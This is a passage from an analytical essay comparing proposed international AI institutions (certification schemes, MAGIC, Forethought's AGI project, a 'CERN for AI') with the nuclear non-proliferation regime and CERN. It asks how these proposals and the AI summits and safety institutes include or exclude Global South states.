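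The Governance Organization most resembles the IAEA, but it could be much milder. In its mildest form, governments would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stronger version would audit national regulators, and the strongest would detect and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. To get states to join, they suggested offering money and technical help, but also making access to AI or computing power conditional on taking part. Members could also restrict imports of AI from countries without certification, as they close their airspace to flights from countries that fail international aviation standards.

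The Collaborative would serve the same purpose as Article IV of the NPT, giving the technology to countries that accepted the rules. But the NPT put the restriction and the reward in one text. Ho and colleagues put them in separate institutions, so governments could set up the Governance Organization to enforce the rules and never create the Collaborative. Ho and colleagues had doubts about the Collaborative themselves, because poorer countries need electricity, training and local firms as well as access to a model, and because a general-purpose model that is safe to distribute everywhere may be hard to find. Neither problem would prevent governments from creating the Governance Organization alone.

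Trager and colleagues worked out one version of that body in much more detail. Their International AI Organization would certify a country's system of regulation, not its companies or their projects. In one version of the standard, a certified country would have to license three things:

- the development and release of any frontier model trained with more than a set number of operations, for example 10²⁴ (a one followed by 24 zeros);
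- any company that trains models with more than a set amount of compute;
- any data centre above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips.

Auditors would check both that a country had passed the required law and that its regulator could enforce it. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips, models and other AI products to those countries. In the strictest version, a country must apply these bans to keep its own certificate. Governments usually hope that others will bear the cost of sanctions, and this requirement is meant to solve that problem by making enforcement the default, so that a government would need to make an effort to avoid it.

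The scheme's eligibility rules are plainly fairer than the NPT's. It has no equivalent of the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so any country could qualify at any time, and Trager and colleagues wanted states without frontier companies to sit on the board.

Other features look more like the nuclear order. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Home governments would inspect the leading companies, because international staff might learn and leak technical secrets. The United States would therefore oversee OpenAI and Anthropic. Countries that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies directly. This service would be useful, and voluntary in the basic design, but international inspectors would again visit the weaker states and not the strongest. Trager and colleagues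 also considered protecting technical secrets by letting a frontier state recommend a standard without revealing the technical reason for it, so latecomers would have to follow a rule whose basis they could not examine.

No treaty establishes either design. According to Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), governments that discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 had neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious institution.

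### How a middle-income exporter could fail

A hypothetical country exports $40 billion of goods and services a year. AI helps design or deliver $4 billion of these exports, and $3 billion of that goes to certified states. One local company has trained a model for engineering and customer service in the national language. Training took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations in a data centre with 1,500 advanced chips, so the company, the model and the data centre all need licences.

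The auditors find a good law, but the regulator has eight employees, none of whom can check whether a training run matched what the company declared. The country fails because it can't enforce the law, although nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

The import bans then take effect, and car-parts makers that used the local model in their designs lose their orders from certified states. If the rule concerns only where the AI was trained, they can make their parts acceptable again by switching to an American or Chinese model, assuming that the United States or China has a certificate. The country's only AI developer then loses its customers to a foreign competitor, so the safety rule has worked like a tariff in favour of companies that were already ahead.

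If certified states also apply the export controls, the car-parts makers cannot buy the foreign model either, and the data centre cannot replace its chips as they wear out. Any certified supplier that sells to the country anyway risks losing its own certificate. The country can design parts without AI, or it can turn to any large power that has stayed outside the scheme and become dependent on that power.

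It could also complain to the World Trade Organization. Judges would weigh the importance of the safety goal, how much the ban contributes to it, how far the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. The exporter has a decent argument on the last point, because certified states could have tested this one model instead of penalising the whole country. Trager and colleagues thought that controls based on agreed international standards would probably survive if they reduced the risk effectively. But a case might take years, and the exporter would have lost the orders by then.

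The quickest way back is to ask the organisation to monitor the company, while the government keeps the power to impose fines. Civil aviation offers an encouraging precedent. After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, the UN's aviation agency sent staff, and specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave on-site training until the country had resolved the safety concern. If monitoring costs our exporter $20 million a year, any finance minister would pay, because the trade at risk is worth $3 billion, or 150 times as much.

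A supporter of the scheme would say it has worked, because a country with weak oversight now has better oversight and took on only a modest burden to get it. A critic would say the country consented only because refusing would have done it too much harm. Both descriptions are accurate, but the critic's matters more if the standard's requirements have little to do with danger, or if the exporting country had no real part in writing them.

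The penalty would be much weaker if the United States refused certification, as its rejection of global governance suggests it might. Few other countries would enforce the penalty, because they would have to ban products made with American AI, which most of them use, and would lose access to the supplier of most of the world's computing power. Trager and colleagues concede that the strict version of the scheme could unravel if a few key markets left. The penalty is thus strongest against countries with little frontier AI and weakest against the country with the most. Even if the text looked fair, this would also be a two-tier order, based on market size instead of a cutoff date.

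Similar schemes give some grounds for optimism about compliance. The share of countries that met the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which audits national controls on money laundering, rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. However, Trager and colleagues warn that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. Most countries could likewise come to pass an AI body's audits without anyone being much safer.

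### What the nuclear record does for the critics

The critics are right about the disarmament promise. The non-nuclear parties kept to a restriction that inspectors could verify, but nobody could enforce the promise they accepted in exchange. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but chiefly through deals and decisions in Washington and Moscow, and all five nuclear-weapon states still have arsenals. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declared unanimously that states must pursue disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion. Singh noted two years later that none of the established nuclear powers had supported the judgment.

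The claim that the treaty was imposed on the South is harder to defend. The American Society of International Law's reprint of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) gives the General Assembly's vote of June 1968 as 95 in favour, 4 against and 21 abstentions. The IAEA's record of the vote shows that Tanzania, Zambia, Cuba and Albania opposed the treaty and that 13 of the 21 abstentions were African. India, Brazil and Argentina also abstained, as did France, Spain and Portugal. Most of the reluctant countries were therefore Southern, but so were many of the supporters. All four opponents and every abstainer except India later joined. The only other UN members that have never joined are Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan.

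The fact that states joined the NPT does not prove that it is fair, because the suppliers' rules put those that stayed out at a disadvantage, much as certification would in the exporter's case. But non-nuclear states also gained some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, a benefit with no direct connection to the five powers. Latin American governments wanted that assurance enough to arrange it themselves through the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region and opened for signature in February 1967, more than a year before the NPT. Brazil and Argentina had rival nuclear programmes and stayed out of the NPT until the 1990s, yet in 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other.

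Africa followed with the Treaty of Pelindaba in 1996, after South Africa had dismantled the six bombs that its apartheid government built. In both regions the ban applies equally to every member, and the nuclear powers can sign separate protocols promising not to use nuclear weapons against those members. Article VII of the NPT protects the right to make such treaties.

For half a century, Southern states have objected to a nuclear ban that exempts the strongest states. In 2017 many of them helped negotiate a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, though no nuclear-armed state has joined it. This history suggests that they do not see restraint itself as a colonial imposition. An AI treaty that put the same limits on every developer would have a much better claim to their support than one that licensed the current leaders and excluded others.

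Nuclear-weapon-free zones are less useful as a direct model. A region can declare itself free of nuclear weapons because inspectors can confirm that it has none and because bombs, unlike AI models, cannot be downloaded from another continent. An African or Latin American ban on dangerous AI would not keep out a model that someone runs from abroad. The nuclear inspection agency that Brazil and Argentina share is a better model. Countries that cannot each afford an AI regulator could run one together, and an international body could certify the group. The NPT offers a precedent, since it lets states conclude inspection agreements jointly.

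### Where AI is different

Unlike nuclear weapons, frontier AI belongs to companies. Chesterman observes that a small number of private firms decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. A treaty between states can affect those decisions only if governments are willing and able to control the firms. Private ownership also changes whom inspectors need to visit. NPT safeguards are meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, so it makes some sense to concentrate on those that do not have it. An AI agency that worked the same way would inspect data centres in Kenya but not in California, and would miss nearly all the systems that worry its supporters. In this respect, safety and fairness both require inspections to start with the leaders in AI.

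Great-power politics may still favour a two-tier order. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the Security Council have rival interests in AI, since each wants to learn the others' secrets and protect its own. But they share an interest in preventing smaller actors from using the technology to threaten them, for instance through models that anyone can download. If so, the easiest agreement for them to reach is one that restrains everyone else.

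Civilian use also makes a mistake more harmful. A country that could not import nuclear equipment in 1980 had to generate electricity in other ways. Billions of people already use AI, in almost every kind of work, and Ho and colleagues saw this as a reason to confine any Governance Organization to the few systems that pose global risks. The case of the exporter's car parts shows what happens when a penalty is broader than that.

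A two-tier order would be harder to maintain in AI than in nuclear technology because software can be copied. Nabil argues that a body modelled on the IAEA would suit AI poorly, since many of the things a developer needs, such as data, algorithms and trained models, are digital and easier to get than fissile material. Thieves can copy a trained model without removing the original, and using it takes far less computing power than training it. Ho and colleagues cite research which found that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $30 million to train in 2023 would cost a little under $1 million three years later. Latecomers can therefore match earlier frontier models without anyone's permission, as long as they can get chips, which is one reason governments that want to hold them back have focused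 on chips.

Falling costs also make it difficult to set a fair threshold. Trager and colleagues expected that regulators would have to adjust the number of operations that triggers a licence. If the threshold stays at 10²⁴ operations, it will first cover a few leaders and later cover ordinary companies in many countries, whose models can do no more than others already in wide use. If regulators lower it because better methods produce equally dangerous models with less computation, it will cover latecomers even sooner. If they raise it to keep pace with the frontier, latecomers will be exempt, but so will models that the same regulators considered dangerous a few years before. Each option shifts the burden between leaders and latecomers, so engineers cannot give negotiators a neutral threshold.

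The most serious difference is that there is no agreed line between peaceful and dangerous AI models. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while a weapon usually needs around 90%, and inspectors can measure the enrichment level. The line is imperfect because the same centrifuges can produce both, but it gives meaning to the right to peaceful use in Article IV. No comparable measurement exists for a model that can help one person design a vaccine and another design a pathogen. Governments mostly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, as Nabil points out, but they have no such consensus on the long-term risks of AI. Without an agreed line, a right to "peaceful AI" could cover almost everything, or only what the standard-setting body decided to allow.

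Unlike the non-nuclear states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, a state behind in AI that signed an AI treaty today would not know what it was giving up. The organisation would decide later which capabilities were too dangerous and would revise the list as models improved. Taking part in the founding conference would do little to protect that state if the most advanced states then controlled the revisions.

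## Would a CERN for AI include poorer states?

Unlike an inspection agency, a shared laboratory could put some chips and models into common ownership, which is roughly what the Southern networks wanted when they asked the UN for a "CERN for AI". Others have used CERN as a model for a single project that would be the only one legally allowed to build the most advanced AI. CERN itself shares its results openly but is much more selective about its members.

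### Who runs CERN, and who pays

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the laboratory to publish its results and bars it from military work. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members, all European except Israel, and 11 associate members, including Brazil, Chile, India and Pakistan. No African state belongs to either group, though Algeria, Egypt, Morocco, South Africa and Tunisia have cooperation agreements.

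CERN has accepted applications from every region since 2010, but existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one. According to *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017), an applicant needs a solid base in particle physics, a sufficiently developed industry and a government willing to support basic research. The applicant must also spend at least two years as an associate before becoming a full member.

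Each CERN member has one vote in the Council, the governing body, so Estonia's vote counts as much as Germany's although Germany pays about 120 times as much. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two-thirds of those voting. But according to CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010), the Finance Committee could recommend a scale of dues only if the members in favour paid at least 51% of all contributions. With their 2026 shares, Germany, Britain, France and Italy could together block a recommendation under that rule.

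CERN's associate member states can attend Council meetings, except closed sessions, but cannot vote. Their citizens can take fixed-term posts and their companies can bid for contracts, up to a ceiling that depends on what the country pays.

CERN divides its costs in proportion to net national income (roughly, a country's income minus the wear on its buildings and machines), averaged over three years. A poor member therefore pays about the same share of its income as a rich one, unless the Council votes to reduce its dues because its income per head is low. The Council can also make exceptions in an emergency. After Russia's invasion, CERN waived the second instalment of Ukraine's 2022 payment, and the full members covered the 500,000 Swiss francs.

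CERN set its members' dues for 2026 at CHF 1.23 billion in total, ranging from CHF 252 million for Germany to CHF 2.07 million for Estonia. Under the rules Tsesmelis described, an ordinary associate member paid at least 10% of what it would owe as a full member, with a minimum of CHF 1 million. If those rules still apply, we can roughly estimate what poorer countries would pay.

| Country | Yearly dues as an associate | Yearly dues as a full member |
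|---|---|---|
| India | CHF 18.9 million | up to CHF 189 million |
| Brazil | CHF 11.0 million | up to CHF 110 million |
| Pakistan | CHF 2.0 million | up to CHF 20 million |
| A low-income country with a quarter of Estonia's national income | CHF 1.0 million | about CHF 0.5 million |

The associate dues for India, Brazil and Pakistan are the actual amounts for 2026. The low-income country is hypothetical, though several African economies are about that size. Because of the CHF 1 million minimum, its dues as a non-voting associate would be twice its dues as a voting member, and it could not become a member without first being an associate.

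A country that joins CERN now must also help pay for machines that earlier members have already built, and CERN uses the money to reduce those members' dues. This is reasonable among European states of similar wealth. If an AI laboratory did the same, the countries with the least compute would be refunding those that started first.

Most governments could afford CERN's minimum contribution of CHF 1 million a year, but a frontier AI laboratory would cost far more than CERN. Even with twenty times CERN's budget, it would have only about a twentieth of the $670 billion that the largest American technology companies will spend on compute clusters in a year. At that size, it would charge Pakistan around CHF 40 million as an associate and up to CHF 400 million as a full member. If the minimum rose in proportion, a low-income country paying it would owe CHF 20 million, which its finance minister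 would have to weigh against spending on clinics and teachers.

### The open laboratory and the exclusive one

In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) argues for an open laboratory. Governments would pay for a frontier AI system that researchers could use for free for ordinary work, and larger projects would apply for more compute. He wrote after OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, with a model that outsiders could not use. He fears a "two-tier scientific system" in which company staff and their chosen partners have tools that nobody else can buy. Researchers also need to know that a company's model will not absorb their unpublished ideas and reproduce them.

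He would start with the European Union and Canada, which are both spending public money on compute and drawing closer politically. That would leave out most of the world, but it would not restrict what those countries or private companies could do. A country outside the project would be no worse off than it is now, except that its scientists might fall further behind their European colleagues.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the exclusive kind in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that match or exceed people at most kinds of intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train models above a set amount of computation. They suggested starting the ban for everyone else at 10²⁴ operations, the figure that Trager and colleagues gave as an example of when a developer should need a licence. The middle-income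 exporter whose engineering model slightly exceeded that figure could not fix its problem by hiring better regulators, because the model itself would be illegal.

Governments that signed the treaty would order cloud companies to refuse training runs above the limit. They would also keep a register of advanced chips and withhold chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment from any state that refused to sign or broke the rules. MAGIC would lower the limit as better methods reduced the computing power needed to train dangerous models.

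Hausenloy and colleagues' main reason for exclusivity is that a model may become dangerous during training, so testing a finished model may come too late. They want people watching from the start who can stop the run, and think this is possible only if all such work happens in one place. They also argue that a monopoly would end the race between developers. They expect safer designs to be slower or less capable at first, so a company that adopted them would lose customers to one that did not. MAGIC would have no competitors, so it could wait, and it would stop building whenever it could not show that the next model was safe. A single site is also easier to protect against thieves.

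These reasons deserve more weight than critics of closed clubs usually give them. If a badly controlled model could kill people everywhere, a public laboratory that raced to match OpenAI would add to the danger, however fairly it shared its compute. CERN's duty to publish would also be dangerous if the results showed how to build a more powerful model. But the argument for a monopoly holds only if the danger is large and compute remains a good guide to it. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that compute may not remain a good guide, and they do not discuss whether governments would agree to the ban.

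### Where the charge of a closed club applies

Countries outside CERN may build any accelerator they can afford. MAGIC would restrict all countries, members or not, and those that refused to sign would also lose access to chips.

MAGIC is still fairer than the nuclear order in one respect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, whereas MAGIC would stop American and Chinese companies, like everyone else, from doing frontier development. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that developing countries would gain from signing, because they cannot control foreign technology companies alone and may suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous systems. All nations could sign, but the signatories would then be unequal.

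Poorer states with few AI specialists would probably have few or none on MAGIC's staff, because the laboratory would choose its scientists by expertise, security checks and conflicts of interest, with international representation "as possible". Hausenloy and colleagues accept this when they recommend "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". A small group would therefore hold the knowledge from research that all the signatories had agreed to restrict.

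Secrecy would make that division hard to change. The scientists would work in separate compartments on an isolated network, under agreements backed by the threat of prison, and would vet their findings before sharing them even with researchers from signatory states. A government with no staff there could not tell whether MAGIC had withheld a discovery because it was dangerous or because a more powerful member wanted to keep it. Scientists from poorer states could also bring little home, because staff would have to sign non-compete clauses. A Kenyan engineer who left MAGIC, for example, could not join a similar AI project in Nairobi. CERN, by contrast, lists the training of scientists and engineers as part of its mission.

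In return, MAGIC would share its benefits "equitably" among the signatories. It would first share scientific discoveries, perhaps new medicines, which cost little to pass on once made. Later, if general-purpose systems proved safe, the members would divide the profits from using them. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would remain legal everywhere. The proposal has no formula for dividing the profits, whereas CERN's convention fixes both what a member owes and how many votes it has. A poorer state would give up something definite in exchange for a share that others had yet to define. It would also have the most bargaining power before it signed, when the founders still needed its agreement to make the ban effective.

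Hausenloy and colleagues cite the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, as a precedent, and credit it with giving developing countries access to lifesaving medicines. This precedent should worry poorer states, because TRIPS required most developing countries to grant patents on medicines. Southern governments and health campaigners then spent years fighting for the right to use the agreement's exceptions, and won a clear statement of that right only in 2001.

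The companion policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), promises "democratic oversight", with innovation resuming once world leaders and AI experts decide it is safe. It matters which leaders decide, because Hausenloy and colleagues expect the project to begin with bans in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most frontier development. Those countries would probably write the treaty that others later joined.

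A more recent plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, would make influence depend on money. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries the plan treats as essential to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). None of the nine belongs to the Global South. Members would invest in return for shares and would ban frontier training outside the project. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, and their votes would depend on their shares. If the project cost $100 billion, a seat would cost over $1 billion. Six of CERN's 25 members pay less than 1% of its budget and would have no seat under such a rule.

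The model is Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that members' votes depended on how much they used the system, and that a private American company managed it for the first 15 years. The AI version would likewise leave daily decisions to the United States and give its partners influence over a few others. Forethought argues, probably correctly, that Washington is more likely to accept such an arrangement.

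Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes giving benefits to countries outside the project so that they have less reason to steal models or start a race of their own, and adds that this is also fairer. The first reason applies most to countries capable of theft or racing, so Russia would have a stronger claim on that basis than Malawi.

### Would open access reach the poorest countries?

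CERN's own record suggests that a CERN for AI could exclude poorer states. CERN requires members to have a physics base and a developed industry, which rules out the countries that would need the most help to acquire them. Scientists from non-member states can work there, but their institutes and funding agencies have to pay for their part of an experiment. In 2017, North Americans dominated the users from non-member states, according to Tsesmelis, and recent growth had come mostly from Asia-Pacific and Latin America. Access for non-members mainly helped countries that already had physicists and could pay for their work.

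An AI laboratory could reach further because its users would not have to be AI researchers. Koukoulopoulos wants it to offer simple conversational tools as well as large-scale compute. An agronomist in Malawi could use such tools to analyse crop trials, and an epidemiologist could use them to model an outbreak. They would still need data, a salary, time for research and a model that worked well in the languages of their sources. A country with very few scientists in any field would gain little from free access until it had trained more, so a laboratory that meant to include it would also have to pay for fellowships and university posts.

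Unreliable power is a smaller obstacle to using a distant laboratory than to hosting one. A long calculation in Finland keeps running during a blackout in Lilongwe, where the user needs only enough electricity and bandwidth to send the job and collect the result. But the data centre, its skilled jobs and legal control over the machines would stay where the electricity is reliable. If the laboratory's members could cut off a foreign university at will, that university would depend on them as it now depends on a company.

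### What governments are paying for

No government has adopted MAGIC or Forethought's plan. Public money is going to the open kind of project, nearly all of it in Europe. In February 2025 the European Commission (2025) described its planned "AI gigafactories", large public-private data centres for training advanced models, as "akin to a CERN for AI". It has since increased the planned number from four to seven. The gigafactories resemble CERN less than this description suggests, because industry must supply at least 65% of the investment and the centres have no common research programme.

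According to Agence Europe, 18 of the EU's 27 members have signed the joint procurement agreement. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia have not. The tender is open to EU members and to countries "sharing the same values", which leaves the EU to judge who qualifies. According to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, the 18 governments have promised about €3 billion, while the other nine cited pressure on their budgets. The Dutch government said it had no room for the commitment, and a cost that deters the Netherlands would deter almost any country in Africa.

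The nearest thing to a shared laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports resources of more than €1 billion for the first phase. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD and the German group Schwarz Digits, account for €800 million over five years, provided as money, computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are considering a further 100 million hours of GPU time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If they reserved 1% for researchers in low-income countries, that would provide about 114 chips year-round, which is tiny by frontier standards but would be useful to a university with no such chips.

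HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA* reports that at the same summit, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, complained that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year. Europe shares this grievance with other latecomers, and it has the money to respond by building its own laboratory.

A smaller EU scheme called RAISE collects contributions for scientists who want to use AI. In October 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* listed Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French developer Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first donors. Donors can give computing time, models, training or fellowships, but the scheme is meant to help researchers in Europe.

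None of these projects has a founding member from the Global South. The Future AI Initiative's computing consortium is supposed to admit other states, and its non-profit laboratory, which should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, has promised open science. But the laboratory also hopes to start companies based on some of its results, and the founders have not yet chosen the licences for its findings and models. If a model is freely licensed, a university in Dakar or Dhaka could build on it without its government joining the consortium.

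## Who shapes the AI safety summits and institutes?

Governments have held four AI summits and set up institutes to test advanced models, though nobody has yet built an AI inspectorate or a shared global laboratory. Critics' charge that this coordination is a closed club can therefore be checked against guest lists, declarations and test plans. A government can attend a summit without setting its agenda, and even one that helps set the agenda may not change what any AI company does afterwards. Southern governments have attended since the first summit, but none hosted one alone until 2026, and it is hard to find a case in which they changed a frontier developer's conduct.

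### From safety to action to impact

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with about 100 participants (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*). The Bletchley Declaration dealt mainly with the risks of the most capable models. Its 28 signatories included Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, as well as China. The South was therefore not simply excluded, but Britain chose both the guests and the subject. According to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, a smaller group of ten countries signed a separate statement on safety testing with the leading AI companies, and Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not among them.

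South Korea and Britain ran the second summit in May 2024, partly online, and added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a survey of 40 countries by research institutes in Beijing, records that Chile, India and Indonesia signed the ministerial statement. Brazil and China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul, while Mexico signed only in Seoul. Again, a smaller group produced the more lasting result when ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their safety institutes.

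France hosted the "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, with India as co-host and more than 1,000 participants. Research ICT Africa counts 61 signatories to the summit's declaration, the first in the series to call for wider access to AI to narrow digital divides. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa signed, while the United States and Britain refused. Safety was already no longer the central topic by then, and the host was a rich country whose president used the summit to promote French AI companies. Southern governments may have welcomed the shift away from safety, but they did not bring it about alone.

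India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first summit with a Southern country as its main host. More than 100 countries took part and 88 signed the New Delhi Declaration. Research ICT Africa gives the South 75% of the signatories and the North 35%. These shares add up to more than 100%, but even a Southern share of 65% would mean about 57 countries. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants, a figure hardly comparable with Bletchley's 100 because New Delhi was the first summit to admit people without an invitation and had an AI exhibition attached. The official themes were people, planet and progress. The declaration set up voluntary projects such as a charter on affordable access to basic AI resources and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy systems.

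### Why a Southern host did not end the dispute

A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, doubted that India's agenda would represent the Global South. Rwanda, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates compete with India for investment, and India exports its software platforms to other Southern countries. India presents itself as the world's "use case capital", a place to apply AI on a huge scale, but relies on American companies for the models and computing power. The institute cited India's digital payments network as a warning. The government built it on an open protocol and presented it as an alternative to big technology companies, yet Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate it.

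The AI Now Institute also objected to the summit format that India inherited. Since Bletchley, organisers have reserved the second day for closed talks between governments and companies, with very few civil-society groups present. Companies make voluntary pledges there and can then point to them as progress. The pledges focus mostly on future risks from the most advanced systems, and much less on labour, competition or children's safety online.

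Alanoca and Okolo found much of this confirmed at the New Delhi summit. Its dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and civil-society organisations had no part in the main discussions on the day the heads of large technology companies appeared. Research ICT Africa called the declaration's commitments "minimal and operationally thin", since the text has little on how countries without infrastructure or capital would get them. Private and public pledges of about $250 billion for infrastructure and research overshadowed the declaration.

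The New Delhi declaration probably committed its signatories to little partly because 88 governments with rival interests had to be able to sign it within a week. The Bletchley Declaration was no more binding. A better criticism is that New Delhi produced no lasting group of governments comparable to the one formed in Paris, a coalition on AI's environmental costs whose 11 governments included Chile, India, Kenya and Morocco. Bletchley and Seoul had also led to new safety institutes. India controlled the agenda for a week, but other Southern states gained no standing body through which to pursue it.

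The summit moves to Geneva in 2027. Delegates from poor countries will face expensive hotels and slow visas. Alanoca and Okolo ask the organisers to help those who need it most.

### What the participation counts measure

The count of 118 countries outside every major AI initiative comes from the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert body that Guterres appointed. The experts chose the following seven texts and groups:

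- the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, both from 2019;
- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich countries;
- a 2023 statement by ministers of the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies;
- the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial text;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.

A country counted as a participant only if it had taken part in its own right, so membership of the European Union or African Union was not enough. The count excluded purely regional initiatives and the UN's own texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every government had adopted. The 118 countries were therefore absent from initiatives founded mostly by rich states, but many of them had taken some part in AI governance elsewhere.

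The finding that only seven countries belonged to every initiative depends heavily on the sample. The seven are the members of the G7, and one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which no other country could join. Without that statement, nine countries would have belonged to every initiative. The number belonging to none would still be 118, since every G7 member also belonged to the other initiatives. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western states.

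A second figure is much weaker. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, report that only six of 40 surveyed countries had signed all five key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety: Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The underlying survey is the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which Zeng also directed. Two of its five items concern military AI, and another is the first meeting of the safety institutes' network, which was a gathering of members, not a document open for signature. South Africa is the only African country in the sample, so the figure leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which both signed at Bletchley. Some of the countries outside the six are in the Global North. Denmark, Norway, Poland and Sweden signed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul text, although the EU signed the Bletchley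 Declaration in its own right.

Signatures can also mislead about who shaped a text. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, point out that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, yet none had signed it by July 2025. Okolo and Raji argue that signing a finished declaration at a summit is not inclusion in any useful sense, and they want Southern states to help originate agreements. An invitation to a summit can fall far short of that. Brookings reports that France involved Brazil, India and Kenya as partner countries in the 2026 G7 summit, while the G7 leaders adopted the declarations.

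Southern governments have written their own declarations on AI. Ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean agreed on the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics in October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit. In April 2025 Rwanda hosted a summit for more than 2,000 delegates, and 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the summit's declaration on AI. The 2024 UN count excluded regional initiatives, so it would have missed both kinds of meeting. Southern governments controlled the agenda for these declarations, but the companies that build frontier models are based elsewhere.

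### Who tests the models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Several are now called security institutes. The American and British governments announced the first two at the time of the Bletchley summit. According to *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), the network that grew out of the Seoul agreement has eleven members, and only Kenya and Singapore are from the Global South. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, which leaves Kenya as the only member to represent the Global South's poorer countries.

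China is outside the network but has its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the experts the association put forward seemed sincerely worried about catastrophic risks and wanted common international standards. Carnegie expected them to have trouble working with the United States, which had just renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

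Membership gives a country limited power. Safety institutes can usually test frontier models only if the companies that own them agree. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that the average institute has a budget of about $10 million and a few dozen staff. A founding member with hundreds of specialists, such as Britain, can still design tests that others follow. Kenya has the right to take part but so far has little of the equipment or staff it would need to check a frontier model independently.

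Having an AI safety institute doesn't prove that a country does safety work. The *Global Index for AI Safety* found that nine countries and the EU had designated one by early 2025. It counted Argentina among the nine, but the institute listed for Argentina is a unit that the security ministry set up to use AI against crime.

### Which harms count as safety

Even a network with 50 Southern members might test for the wrong things, as Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. Orembo, who serves in Nairobi on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when particular institutions use it on particular people. Model risks include helping someone build a biological weapon, while deployment risks include a credit-scoring program that quietly refuses informal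 workers or a welfare system that offers no appeal.

Orembo accepts that the model risks are real but objects that a model can pass every frontier test and still do harm elsewhere, because the tests take for granted the conditions in which the model is used. A published safety report is useful where journalists read it, a regulator can act on it and courts hear complaints, but it may have no consequences in a country without these institutions. She also cites a preliminary finding from the UN's scientific panel on AI that systems are least predictable in low-resource settings. In one of the panel's examples, a machine translated the word for "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

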